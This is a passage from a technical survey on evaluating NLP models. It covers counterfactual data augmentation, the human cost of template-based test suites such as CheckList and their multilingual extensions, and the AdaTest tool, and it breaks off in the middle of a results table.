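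Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found no such benefit for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 SNLI examples, most of them edits by Kaushik and colleagues, and compared it with models trained on 8,300 unedited examples. The model trained with the edits did no better on MultiNLI, which has more varied sources. On test examples with an irrelevant negation added, it did worse than a model trained on only the 1,700 examples from which the edits were made.

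The edited data was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. This is partly inevitable, because a small edit repeats most of the original sentence.

### A toy model of narrow edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how edits can fail to help or even do harm. In one example, the premise describes a lady's two children eating a pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". The verb and the number are both robust features, whose relation to the answer stays the same in new data. A spurious feature, such as a word the original workers happened to favour, is related to the answer only in the training data.

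A simplified version of their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, two robust features r₁ and r₂, and a spurious feature s:

r₁ = m₁y + noise

r₂ = m₂y + noise

s = y + noise

The noise terms are independent, with variance 1, and m₁² + m₂² = 1. Let a = m₁², the share of the robust signal that r₁ carries. A linear model fitted by least squares predicts y from the three features, and its weights depend on what the editors changed.

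| Training data | Weight on r₁ | Weight on r₂ | Weight on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | m₁/3 | m₂/3 | 1/3 |
| Originals, plus edits to r₁ and r₂ | m₁/2 | m₂/2 | 0 |
| Originals, plus edits to r₁ only | m₁/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 |

When the editors change both robust features, r₁ and r₂, the spurious feature s stays the same while the label flips. It then occurs equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it, as it should. If the editors change only r₁, then r₂ also occurs equally often with both labels, and the model wrongly learns to ignore it too. In the pizza example, "two children" would appear with both answers, so the model would learn to ignore the number of children.

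Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the predictions of the ideal model, which is the one in the second row. They use new data in which s has nothing to do with the label. The errors are:

originals only: 1/6 ≈ 0.17

with edits to r₁ only: 1/2 − a/(1 + a)

If r₁ carries 80% of the robust signal, the narrow edits reduce the error to 0.06. If it carries 20%, they raise it to 0.33, twice the error without edits. The error is the same with and without edits at a = 0.5. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.767, but their stated definitions give 0.5. Under either threshold, edits that cover too little of the robust signal increase the error.

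#### The same effect in real data

Joshi and He looked for this effect by sorting Kaushik and colleagues' inference edits by type and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits, and they trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
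|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and deletions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase swaps did the least harm, probably because the category includes many kinds of change. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since results varied by up to five points between training runs.

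Training on narrow edits does not always hurt accuracy on other types of edit. On BoolQ, training on word swaps improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. The training set also contained nearly 9,000 ordinary examples, which may have preserved the model's use of other features.

Two further results support the explanation. With the number of training examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the researchers included more types of edit. When they kept adding edited data of the same kind, the edited data lost its advantage over ordinary data beyond about 2,000 examples, which fits Huang and colleagues' null result with 8,300 examples.

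The edits also did not help a better model. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on the edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) suggests that requiring small edits is part of the problem. A program made looser changes to film reviews, and models trained on the results did better on most unfamiliar kinds of text than models trained on paid workers' edits. Models trained on the workers' edits still did better on tests made of human-written edits.

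These experiments used paid workers and fine-tuned classifiers. Experts who work through a list of phenomena probably produce more varied edits. But if their list leaves out numbers, a model that ignores numbers can pass the contrast set.

### When edits remove a correlation

The toy model shows what happens when editors leave a feature alone. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, ask more generally when editing removes a correlation between a single word and a label. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the answer. With two labels, this means

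p(y = 1 | word) = 0.5 for every word

By this standard, even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews is spurious, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. This is a strong assumption, and the paper accepts that a program built only to sort film reviews should use the word, and that the standard suits researchers who want to test understanding.

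People who write or select examples distort these probabilities. The paper models this by supposing that a person discards a fraction r of the examples in which the word occurs with the "wrong" label. The probability then becomes

p(y = 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If people discard half of the negative reviews that contain "amazing", two thirds of the remaining reviews with the word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the distortion easier to detect. For a word that occurs n times and has the label y = 1 in a share p̂ of cases, the test statistic is

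z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

With a strict threshold of z = 5, the test flags a word that occurs 100 times only if it appears with the same label at least 75% of the time, while 52.5% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. In SNLI, which has three labels and so a baseline of one third, the test flagged common words such as "for" and "near" as well as words that obviously give away the label, such as "sleeping".

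Now suppose that somebody edits the examples and labels them again. Let q be the original p(y = 1 | word) for a word that the editor leaves in place, and let s be the share of edits that change the label. If the two are independent, the edited examples have

p(y = 1 | word) = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

If q = 0.8, the result is 0.8 when no labels change, 0.5 when half of them do, and 0.2 when all of them do. Changing every label therefore reverses the correlation in the edited examples. Pooling these edits with an equal number of originals cancels out the two correlations, which is why "horror" stopped being a useful clue in Kaushik and colleagues' combined data.

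The general result in *Competency Problems* also covers words that the editor adds or removes. If the original data is biased, editing removes the correlation between a word and the label only if edits change the label half the time, or if the editor adds the word to every text that lacks it and removes it from every text that has it. The second is impossible in practice. The proof also assumes that whether the label changes is independent of which words change, and the paper admits that human editors cannot meet this condition.

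In the expert edits of BoolQ questions, the median share of label changes per word was 0.429, close to one half. Many words in the original questions were associated with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a detectable association. With only 339 edited questions, though, the test could easily miss weaker associations.

For IMDb, the share was 1.00, and the words in the edited reviews were about as strongly associated with the labels as before. To make a review negative, an editor typically removes "great" and inserts "bad", so "bad" still occurs mostly in negative reviews. A model can label many of the edited reviews correctly just by looking for such words.

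#### When edits create a correlation

Edits can strengthen a shortcut when editors keep making the same kind of change. Many people turn a true hypothesis into a false one by adding "not". Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited inference data than in the original SNLI examples. In their tests on MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, RoBERTa got 63.3% right after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on the edits.

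Edits also leave traces that a model can detect. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gardner and colleagues did not offer contrast sets as training data, partly because a model could learn new shortcuts from them.

Experts can look beyond their own intuition, without consulting a model, by running the statistical test on the training data and writing edits around the words it flags. When *Competency Problems* applied the test to pairs of verbs and prepositions in an English parsing dataset, many of the pairs from the parsing contrast set were above or near the threshold. Such correlations may explain why the parser rarely changed its answer. Experts still have to use judgement, because the test also flags legitimate patterns. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never attaches to the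 verb "have" in modern English.

### Human and machine edits compared

If people's edits lack variety, language models might supply more of it. Gill and colleagues made the most direct comparison with human edits, using GPT-4-Turbo to write new questions and edits for CondaQA and DROP. Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students then judged whether human and machine edits followed the dataset's guidelines, without being told which was which. These are the percentages they considered valid:

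| Type of edit | Human | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA: paraphrase the negation | 64.5 | 77.4 |
| CondaQA: change what is negated | 61.3 | 64.5 |
| CondaQA: remove the negation | 90.3 | 83.9 |
| DROP: add a reasoning step | 84.4 | 78.1 |

Each figure covers only about 30 edits, so none of these differences is reliable. More surprisingly, these judges rejected more than a third of the human edits in two of the four categories, although *CORE* (2022), a study of machine-written edits, describes human-supervised data as generally noise-free. Gill and colleagues believe that most of the rejected edits are sound and that the writers interpreted the guidelines more freely.

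The researchers then tested five models on human and machine versions of both datasets. They kept a machine example only if one of the researchers considered it valid and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. The table shows the percentage of groups in which a model got every question right.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, machine | DROP, human | DROP, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
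| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 22.0 | 44.0 |

Gill and colleagues conclude that the machine-written versions are generally easier and rank the models differently on CondaQA, where Llama went from first to last. The CondaQA evidence is weak because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 43 or 44 groups, so a ten-point difference is four or five groups.

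The DROP differences are larger and all in the same direction, but the edits are not the only cause. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the original questions for the machine version, and the models scored 17 to 24 points higher on those even before editing. A fairer test of the edits would have people and a language model edit the same questions.

The study leaves measuring variety to future work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares how people and language models revise essays and finds that the models replace far more of the original words. With GPT-5-mini, vocabulary shifted nearly three times as much as with human revisers. But the revisers were not asked to keep their changes minimal, and replacing more words does not necessarily test more skills.

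Recent evidence on label accuracy is more encouraging, at least when edits are screened first. For *UNMASK* (2026), a reviewer checked 100 machine edits that a language model had already approved. The edits were meant to remove a suspected shortcut without changing the right answer. The label was still correct in 45 of 50 inference examples and 49 of 50 online comments. In the faulty inference examples, the edit had usually turned a clear entailment or contradiction into something merely possible, an error that a hurried check could miss. The overall figure of 94% is a rough estimate because it comes from one reviewer and 100 edits.

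Unscreened edits can fail more obviously. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) examines edits that language models wrote in several languages to change a text's label. Sometimes the models returned the text unchanged, or added a negation that didn't change the label. Sometimes they kept so much of the original wording that the text contradicted itself, for example by saying both that an event had happened and that it had been prohibited.

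## How cost grows with human work

People do four kinds of work on a test suite. They decide what to test, write the tests, check the expected answers, and repeat some of this for each new language, task or version of the model. For a template suite on one task, a rough formula is

human time = D + L × n × (w + c) + R × u

D is the time spent deciding what to test, L is the number of languages, and n is the number of templates per language. Each template takes w minutes to write or translate and c minutes to check. R is the number of later model versions, and u is the time people spend updating the suite for each one. Each additional task needs a separate calculation.

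The formula does not include the number of test cases, because a program generates them by filling the template's slots. In the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", with four negations and five verbs, typing one more noun takes seconds and adds 20 cases. Testing a new behaviour, such as sarcasm, takes much longer, because somebody has to think of it, find a sentence pattern that shows it, fill new lexicons and decide the right answer.

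Bhatt and colleagues report how long this work took for their classifier of offensive content. An hour produced 5 to 7 templates covering one or two capabilities, or roughly 9 to 12 minutes per template. Each annotator took between half a day and two days, at eight hours a day, to write a set of 18 to 25 templates. At the hourly rate, a set should take at most five hours, so the rate probably leaves out some of the work or describes the faster annotators. An annotator who took two days spent at least 38 minutes per template.

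One of these sets generated about 83,000 cases, so even if its author spent the full two days on it, each case took 0.7 seconds of human time.

The annotators told Bhatt and colleagues that writing templates from scratch was hard. They had to compile a vocabulary of insults, decide what counts as offensive, and judge their templates without seeing the model's answers. The researchers suggest having people check templates drafted by a program, since checking is usually easier than writing.

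### Two hours with and without CheckList

The user study in *Beyond Accuracy* shows how much of the benefit comes from knowing what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people from industry and universities to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. All had at least intermediate experience in language technology, but only one had worked on this task before. They had two hours, including time to read the instructions, and wrote only minimum functionality tests.

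The researchers divided them into three equal groups. One group had no guidance beyond the request to explore different capabilities. Another also received CheckList's list of capabilities with short descriptions. The last had the list, the template software and RoBERTa's suggestions for filling slots. These are the averages per person:

| | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
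| Tests | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Total cases | 42 | 51 | 2,670 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The total cases are the product of the two rows above them, so they only approximate the true averages.

With the list, people found an average of 3.3 more serious bugs each, while the number of cases barely changed. Adding templates multiplied the cases by about 50 and raised the average by another 0.7 bugs. With six people per group, the 0.7 difference could easily be due to chance, but the 3.3 difference is unlikely to be. People without the list tested spelling, vocabulary and synonyms, and occasionally who did what to whom. Together, the other two groups covered every capability.

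Ribeiro and colleagues also argue for the templates, because they observed that people without them often tested the right idea, such as negation, with too few variations to expose the fault. The group with templates had to learn new software within the same two hours, so its advantage might grow in a longer session.

A test counts as a "serious bug" here if the participant rated its failures at least 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 means worth investigating and fixing. Two tests that expose the same weakness therefore count as two bugs, which favours people who write more tests. The ratings seem reasonably consistent, because a new user who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical totals.

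### Five hours with Microsoft's team

The participants in that study were new to the task, so a list of ideas was likely to help them. Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis, and it added new examples whenever it fixed a fault.

The team planned roughly 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests, and had time to implement about 20. Some were new to the researchers as well. The team checked whether the service understood hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and wishes such as "I wish it was good". It also proposed testing complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as "There was no AC".

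The team found many faults it had not known about, but the session had no comparison group, so any five hours of concentrated testing might have found some of them. The researchers also helped with the programming, which a team working alone would have to do itself. The session produced 20 tests in five hours, or one every 15 minutes, but each test took several times as much working time because a whole team attended.

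### What expert edits cost

Experts write counterfactuals one at a time, with no equivalent of slot filling, so twice as many cases take about twice as long. Gardner and colleagues report one to three minutes per edit for most of their datasets, which amounts to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Edits for English parsing took up to 15 minutes each, so 1,000 of them would take up to 250 hours.

For seven of the datasets, the researchers also give the total time for writing and checking the edits. Dividing it by the number of edits gives these averages:

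| Dataset | Edits | Hours | Minutes per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 588 | 70 | 7.1 |
| ROPES | 974 | 65 | 4.0 |
| MATRES | 401 | 25 | 3.7 |
| Quoref | 700 | 35 | 3.0 |
| BoolQ | 339 | 16 | 2.8 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 12 | 1.1 |
| DROP | 947 | 16 | 1.0 |

The first three are above the range of one to three minutes, perhaps because that range covers only the writing. For PERSPECTRUM, the dataset of arguments for and against claims, checking took two thirds of the time. One person spent a minute reversing the claim, and two others then spent a minute each judging whether the argument supported it.

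Longer texts also take more work to edit. An editor of an IMDb film review has to keep the whole review coherent. An NLVR2 editor could change a sentence about two photographs in about 30 seconds, though finding a replacement photograph took two minutes.

DROP's experts were the fastest, but they did not label their edits by type. Taking a few more seconds to label each edit might have saved Gill's team from having to sort them later.

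### Checking every case

Slot filling saves less time if people read every case it produces. Five annotators judged each of HateCheck's 3,901 cases, for a total of 19,505 judgements. One person judging each of the 460 templates and 406 individually written cases once would have made 866 judgements.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) spent $416, including platform fees, to have online workers label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech, or 8.3 cents per comment. The workers earned £9 an hour for a total of 26 hours, so each comment took about 19 seconds. At that speed and price, HateCheck's judgements would take about 100 hours and cost roughly $1,600. HateCheck's annotators also received training, which would add to the cost.

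GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* says human labelling cost roughly ten times as much. That matches the total bills, but the model labelled five times as many comments, and people cost about 77 times as much per label. This comparison excludes the $6.14 spent on filtering the comments with a Llama model beforehand.

Checking templates takes less time than checking every case. At 19 seconds each, the 200 cases of one template take about an hour to read, several times longer than the template usually takes to write. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten instances of each GSM-Symbolic template, which would take about three minutes at that speed. But a reader who samples ten cases may miss an unsuitable word in a long lexicon, so she should read the lexicons too.

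Test cases drafted by a language model still require human work. For *E2Edev* (2025), a benchmark of software development tasks, five experts first wrote requirements and test cases by chatting with a language model. They averaged 6.5 test cases per project, and pooling everyone's cases left only 14 distinct ones. *E2Edev* then used a semi-automatic process in which people validated and corrected generated cases. This produced an average of 15 test cases per project and took 3.5 hours of human work, or about 14 minutes per case. The reported cost of $0.48 per project is too low to include normal wages for that time, so it probably covers only model fees.

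### Extracting templates from translations

A suite in a new language needs a fluent speaker, and a team building a multilingual model may not know one for every language. Machine-translating the finished test cases avoids writing new ones but leaves thousands of sentences to check. *Multilingual CheckList* (K, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a Template Extraction Algorithm that turns the translated sentences back into templates, so that a person has far less to read.

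Suppose that the English template is "The flight to {CITY} was late", with Paris, Rome and London as the cities. The program fills the slot and sends all three sentences to an automatic translator, which might return these French sentences:

- Le vol pour Paris était en retard
- Le vol pour Rome était en retard
- Le vol pour Londres avait du retard

The program builds a graph in which each distinct word is a point, with an arrow from one word to another if the second ever follows the first. Two routes lead from "pour" to "était", one through "Paris" and one through "Rome". When several routes join the same two points with at most two words in between, the program collects those words into a lexicon. Here it gets a slot that "Paris" or "Rome" can fill.

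Next, the program lists the possible templates for each sentence. It can replace each string that appears in a lexicon with a slot or leave it alone, so a sentence with three such strings has 2³ = 8 possible templates. The program then looks for the smallest set of templates that can produce every translated sentence. This is the set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so the program approximates the solution with a greedy search. In the example, "Le vol pour {CITY} était en retard" covers two sentences, and the third remains as it is.

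Each additional matching string doubles the number of possible templates. To keep the search manageable, the program starts with no slots and adds the most useful ones step by step.

Translating one English template often produces several in the new language. Some of the extra templates are necessary because adjectives or verbs have to agree with the noun. Others exist only because the translator was inconsistent.

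The templates must be able to produce all the translated sentences, but they can also produce wrong ones. A template that combines "le vol" or "la nourriture" with "était" and "bon" or "bonne" covers two correct sentences about good flights and good food, but it also produces the ungrammatical "le vol était bonne".

Because the program has no information about what words mean, it may turn sentences about Las Vegas, Las Palmas, New York and New Delhi into one template with a slot for cities, or into separate templates beginning with "Las" and "New". Rare translation errors are easy to spot because the faulty templates they produce match few sentences. In one Hindi example, the correct template matched 187 translations and a garbled one matched 35. But if the translator always renders "poor" in "the service is poor" with the Hindi word for lacking money, the error looks like a normal pattern.

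### Four ways to make a Hindi suite

K and colleagues compared four ways of making suites in Hindi, for sentiment and natural language inference. The starting point was a set of English templates from CheckList and LoNLI, 32 for sentiment and 18 for inference. Six software developers who were native speakers of Hindi did the human work, two for each of three methods:

- writing templates from scratch, given a description of each capability and a couple of English examples
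- translating the English templates by hand
- correcting the templates that the program had extracted from machine translations

The fourth method used the program's templates unchanged. The researchers then tested XLM-R, a multilingual model that they had fine-tuned only on English examples. The total in the following table is the time per template multiplied by the number of templates.

| | From scratch | Translated by hand | Machine output, corrected | Machine output, unchanged |
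|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | | | | |
| Minutes per template | 5.38 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Templates | 17 | 44.5 | 86 | 105 |
| Total minutes | 91 | 92 | 152 | 0 |
| Failure rate (%) | 6.7 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| **Inference** | | | | |
| Minutes per template | 4.69 | 3.67 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Templates | 16 | 22.5 | 51.5 | 54 |
| Total minutes | 75 | 83 | 98 | 0 |
| Failure rate (%) | 60.3 | 53.4 | 45.1 | 48.4 |

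The totals assume that the time per template refers to the templates in the finished suite. If it refers to the 105 sentiment templates that the correctors started with, correcting them took about 186 minutes instead of 152. The totals are approximate either way, because the template counts are averages over two people.

For sentiment, correcting machine output took a third as long per template as writing from scratch, but two thirds longer in total, because there were five times as many templates. Correction also took longer than translating the English suite by hand, at about 4.8 minutes per English template compared with 2.9. For inference, correction took 5.5 minutes and translation 4.6.

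K and colleagues recommend correcting machine output as the best way to extend a suite to many languages. Their timings support this if the aim is a large number of templates, but a team that wants its English tests in Hindi with the least human time would do better to translate them by hand. The extra templates do not test new behaviours, since both methods start from the same English suite, and a model probably passes or fails many of them together.

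The evidence for choosing either correction or translation is weak. For sentiment, correcting a template took only 18 seconds less than translating one, and each figure comes from two people. In Bhatt and colleagues' study, the slowest annotator took up to four times as long as the fastest for a set of similar size.

#### What the human time bought

Ranking the four methods by failure rate gives opposite orders for the two tasks. For sentiment, the corrected machine suite had the highest failure rate and the suite written from scratch the lowest. For inference, the order was reversed. K and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the task may explain this. It may also matter that different people wrote the suites, since in the study of offensive content, templates by different authors gave very different failure rates for the same model.

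They count a high failure rate as a sign of a useful suite, but ungrammatical sentences can also raise it. The correctors had to substantially edit or delete about a third of the machine's templates. Even so, the failure rates on the uncorrected and corrected suites differed by at most 0.4 points for sentiment and 3.3 points for inference.

The researchers also report that the machine-made suites are more varied. They measure the similarity between sentences from different templates and adjust it for the number of templates. If they adjust it by simple division, the measure favours large suites. Lower scores mean more variety, and undoing that division for the sentiment suites gives 8.7 for writing from scratch, 6.3 for translation by hand, 8.3 for corrected machine output and 9.1 for unchanged machine output. The hand-translated suite is then the most varied, and the same is true of the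 inference suites.

K and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 70% of the cases from one suite and tested it on the remaining cases from all four. For sentiment, the model answered 95.3% of cases correctly after training on either machine-made suite, compared with 89.9% for the translated suite and 86.8% for the suite made from scratch. But the two machine-made suites share many templates, so the combined test contained many sentences similar to the training data from either one.

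The writers who worked from scratch used Indian names, an advantage that none of these measures captures. The other suites kept the Western names of the English originals, though a translator or corrector could easily change them if instructed to.

#### Other languages without human work

K and colleagues also ran the program on sentiment templates for nine more languages, and native speakers corrected the French, Gujarati and Swahili output. Across six capabilities, the failure rates before and after correction correlated at 0.97 or higher in each of these three languages. The uncorrected templates therefore gave a good idea of which capabilities were weakest.

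The uncorrected templates were less reliable for comparing languages. On vocabulary, the model failed 24.2% of the English cases and 39.1% of the uncorrected Gujarati ones, a gap of 15 points. Correcting the templates lowered the Gujarati rate to 29.1% and the gap to 5 points, so two thirds of the model's apparent weakness in Gujarati came from faulty templates.

### Newer suites in several languages

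Recent projects still combine machine translation with checks by native speakers. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used Google Translate to translate the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. At least two volunteer native speakers per language checked the templates before a program generated 50 problems from each one, so the volunteers read 100 templates per language instead of 5,000 problems.

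They also checked translations of 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. Some of these prompts ask for capital letters, which Arabic and Hindi don't have. The researchers removed such prompts from every language to keep the results comparable, which left 371. Adding a new writing system therefore means repeating part of the work of deciding what to test.

Careful wording of templates can reduce the work in each language. In *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), a test of how models handle long texts, the templates are worded so that every slot can be filled without changing the sentence's grammar. This works for simple instructions but would rule out many tests of language itself. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) instead presents a framework that handles word forms and tests grammatical features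 in 12 languages.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) has 100 mathematics templates in each of 15 languages. Native speakers translated the templates and adapted currencies, units and cultural references. All of them chose to translate with a language model, usually GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers checked the English templates first, because a mistake there would have spread to every other language.

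To save checking time, they generated 20 problems from each template and had Claude Opus 4.8 solve them. People then reviewed the templates where it made mistakes. One problem asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, which could mean a difference in percentage points or a ratio. This method finds many ambiguous questions quickly, but it misses a faulty template if the model gives the same wrong answer as the formula. Automatic tests also checked that each template's original values reproduced the original problem.

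A team may not need the whole suite in every language. Enevoldsen and colleagues predicted a model's score in a new language from facts such as the model's size and how much text in that language is available online, with a typical error of 6.0 percentage points. Adding results from 10 of the suite's 100 templates in the new language reduced the error to 4.19 points. This method can estimate a model's average accuracy in mathematics, but ten templates are too few to find most of its particular weaknesses.

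### A budget for ten languages

The timings above are enough for a rough estimate of the human work. Suppose a team wants a sentiment suite in ten languages besides English, based on 32 English templates. Four people spend five hours, the length of the Microsoft session, deciding what to test. Someone writes the English templates at six an hour, and the Hindi timings apply to each of the ten other languages. A second native speaker then reads each template for one minute, the same time each PERSPECTRUM judge took. The table gives the hours of work.

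| Work | From scratch | Translated by hand | Machine output, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Writing in English | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Producing ten versions | 15.2 | 15.4 | 25.4 |
| Second reading | 2.8 | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| Total | 38.0 | 48.1 | 65.0 |
| Templates in the ten languages | 170 | 445 | 860 |

Writing from scratch takes the least time here only because the Hindi writers stopped at 17 templates. Producing 445 templates would take about 40 hours from scratch, 15 by translation and 13 by correcting machine translations. These estimates leave out the time to find and instruct twenty native speakers, which could easily exceed the time they spend on the templates. Correction would also take longer in languages where machine translation is worse than it is for Hindi.

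Translating the templates by hand takes about 2.3 hours for each additional language, compared with 25 hours for the planning and the English templates. How the team checks its cases affects the total far more. If each of the 445 templates produces 200 cases, reading all 89,000 at 19 seconds each would take about 460 hours and cost about $7,400 at the online workers' rate. Reading ten cases per template would take 23 hours. GPT-5.2 could label all 89,000 cases for about $100, though someone would still have to review those where its label differs from the expected answer.

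Expert edits cost more in every additional language. At three minutes each, 1,000 edits in each of the ten languages would take 500 hours.

When the developers release a new version of the model, they can rerun the old suite without writing anything. If the same four people hold another five-hour session to look for new weaknesses, that adds 20 hours of work per release, not counting translation of the new tests. A new task, such as detecting duplicate questions, needs its own plan, English templates and ten more translations, so it would take about as much work as the first.

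## Using language models to write the tests

The annotators in Bhatt and colleagues' study found it hard to think of templates from scratch. A language model can suggest thousands of sentences in minutes, but a person or program still has to decide the right answer to each one and whether a failure matters. Tools built since 2021 divide this work between the two very differently. With AdaTest, a person approves every test that enters the suite, while the most automated tools need only a description of the behaviour to look for.

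### AdaTest's testing loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built AdaTest, a tool in which GPT-3 proposes tests for another model, the target. Each test is one input with an expectation, for example that the target should not label "I am a racial minority" negative. The user keeps the tests in a tree of topics, such as "Sensitive" with the subtopics "Racial" and "Immigration", and works on one topic at a time. A round of testing has five steps:

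1. The program copies about seven tests from the topic into a prompt. It tends to put those with the highest failure scores last, where they influence GPT-3 most.
2. GPT-3 writes more tests like them, typically 25 to 150.
3. The program runs these on the target and sorts them by a failure score, such as the probability that the target gives to "negative".
4. The user reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and can group them into subtopics.
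5. The program draws on the tests she kept when it writes the next prompt.

Repeating the loop leads towards failures that the user might not have thought of. One user was looking for negative sentences that a sentiment classifier would call positive. The classifier gave "This is not good" a 0 probability of being positive. A later suggestion, "I didn't think the pizza was any good", scored 0.28, and a similar complaint about Thai escargot scored 0.6. A still later suggestion, "I didn't think the eggs were very good", scored 0.94.

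GPT-3's suggestions do not all have to be right, because the user rejects the bad ones. In the "Sensitive" topic, for instance, GPT-3 proposed "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that is not negative.

Microsoft's sentiment service had passed CheckList's fairness test. Ribeiro and Lundberg started from CheckList cases that had exposed no fairness failures, and after one round of suggestions from a language model they found that the service labelled "I am a racial minority" negative. Further rounds showed that it also labelled "I am hard of hearing" and "I am a cancer survivor" negative.

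The share of failing tests in the finished tree, like the share found by an adversarial search, does not estimate how often the target model fails in general. A team can still run the tree's tests on later versions or on other models. Most topics in this tree also immediately exposed failures in Google's service.

### The five- and tenfold gains

Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest makes people 5 to 10 times as effective at finding bugs. The lower figure comes from an experiment with ten people who had a background in machine learning and language technology. They tested Microsoft's sentiment service and the sentence completions of GPT-2, an early language model. For each topic, they had eight minutes with AdaTest and eight with CheckList, starting with four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, after the researchers had removed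 invalid tests and near-duplicates. Somebody found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

CheckList was at a disadvantage in this study. In its own user study, most of the benefit came from the list of capabilities, which could help much less here because the researchers had already chosen the topics. The measure also counts failures rather than distinct faults, which favours a tool that produces many variations on whatever has just failed. Some variations do matter, though. The sentiment service labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

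The tenfold figure comes from a study of 24 Americans with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, Google Jigsaw's toxicity detector, would label toxic. For each topic they first spent five minutes writing their own statements, with the score updating as they typed, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. Because AdaTest always came second, practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could multiply the rate by at most 2.5, which would leave a fourfold gain from the tool.

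The participants also had to write statements on behalf of the other political side. Six other people then judged whether they might appropriately post the statements attributed to their own side. They accepted statements by actual members of their side about twice as often as statements by people from the other side. Although a language model can supply sentences about a group, a tester from outside the group may therefore keep the wrong ones.

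In a smaller trial, one bilingual speaker tested a commercial translation system for gender errors, splitting 20 minutes between AdaTest and unaided writing. The speaker found 32 bugs with AdaTest and 4 without. The unaided attempts combined 15 subjects, all family members or professions, with 11 predicates. The bugs found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates, in sentences such as "The woman with the red dress is my best friend".

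### Repairing a model and testing it again

AdaTest's second loop, the debugging loop, repairs the target model. The user fine-tunes it on the tests she has collected, mixed with some of its original training data, then runs the testing loop again to find new faults. Retesting matters because the first repair often teaches the model a shortcut. For example, after training on neutral sentences about immigration, a sentiment model also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. The next round of testing exposed this, and the user added negative sentences about immigration to the training data.

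The same thing happened when the researchers trained a duplicate-question model to recognise that asking how to become "more patient" duplicates asking how to become "less irritable". The model then treated "more British" and "less American" as duplicates too. No test in CheckList's suite covered this exact fault.

Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the effect by repairing six badly failing topics in each of two RoBERTa models, using either 50 CheckList cases per topic or the tests from several rounds of AdaTest. The AdaTest sets averaged 42 tests per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on other data.

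| Data | Before repair | CheckList cases | AdaTest cases |
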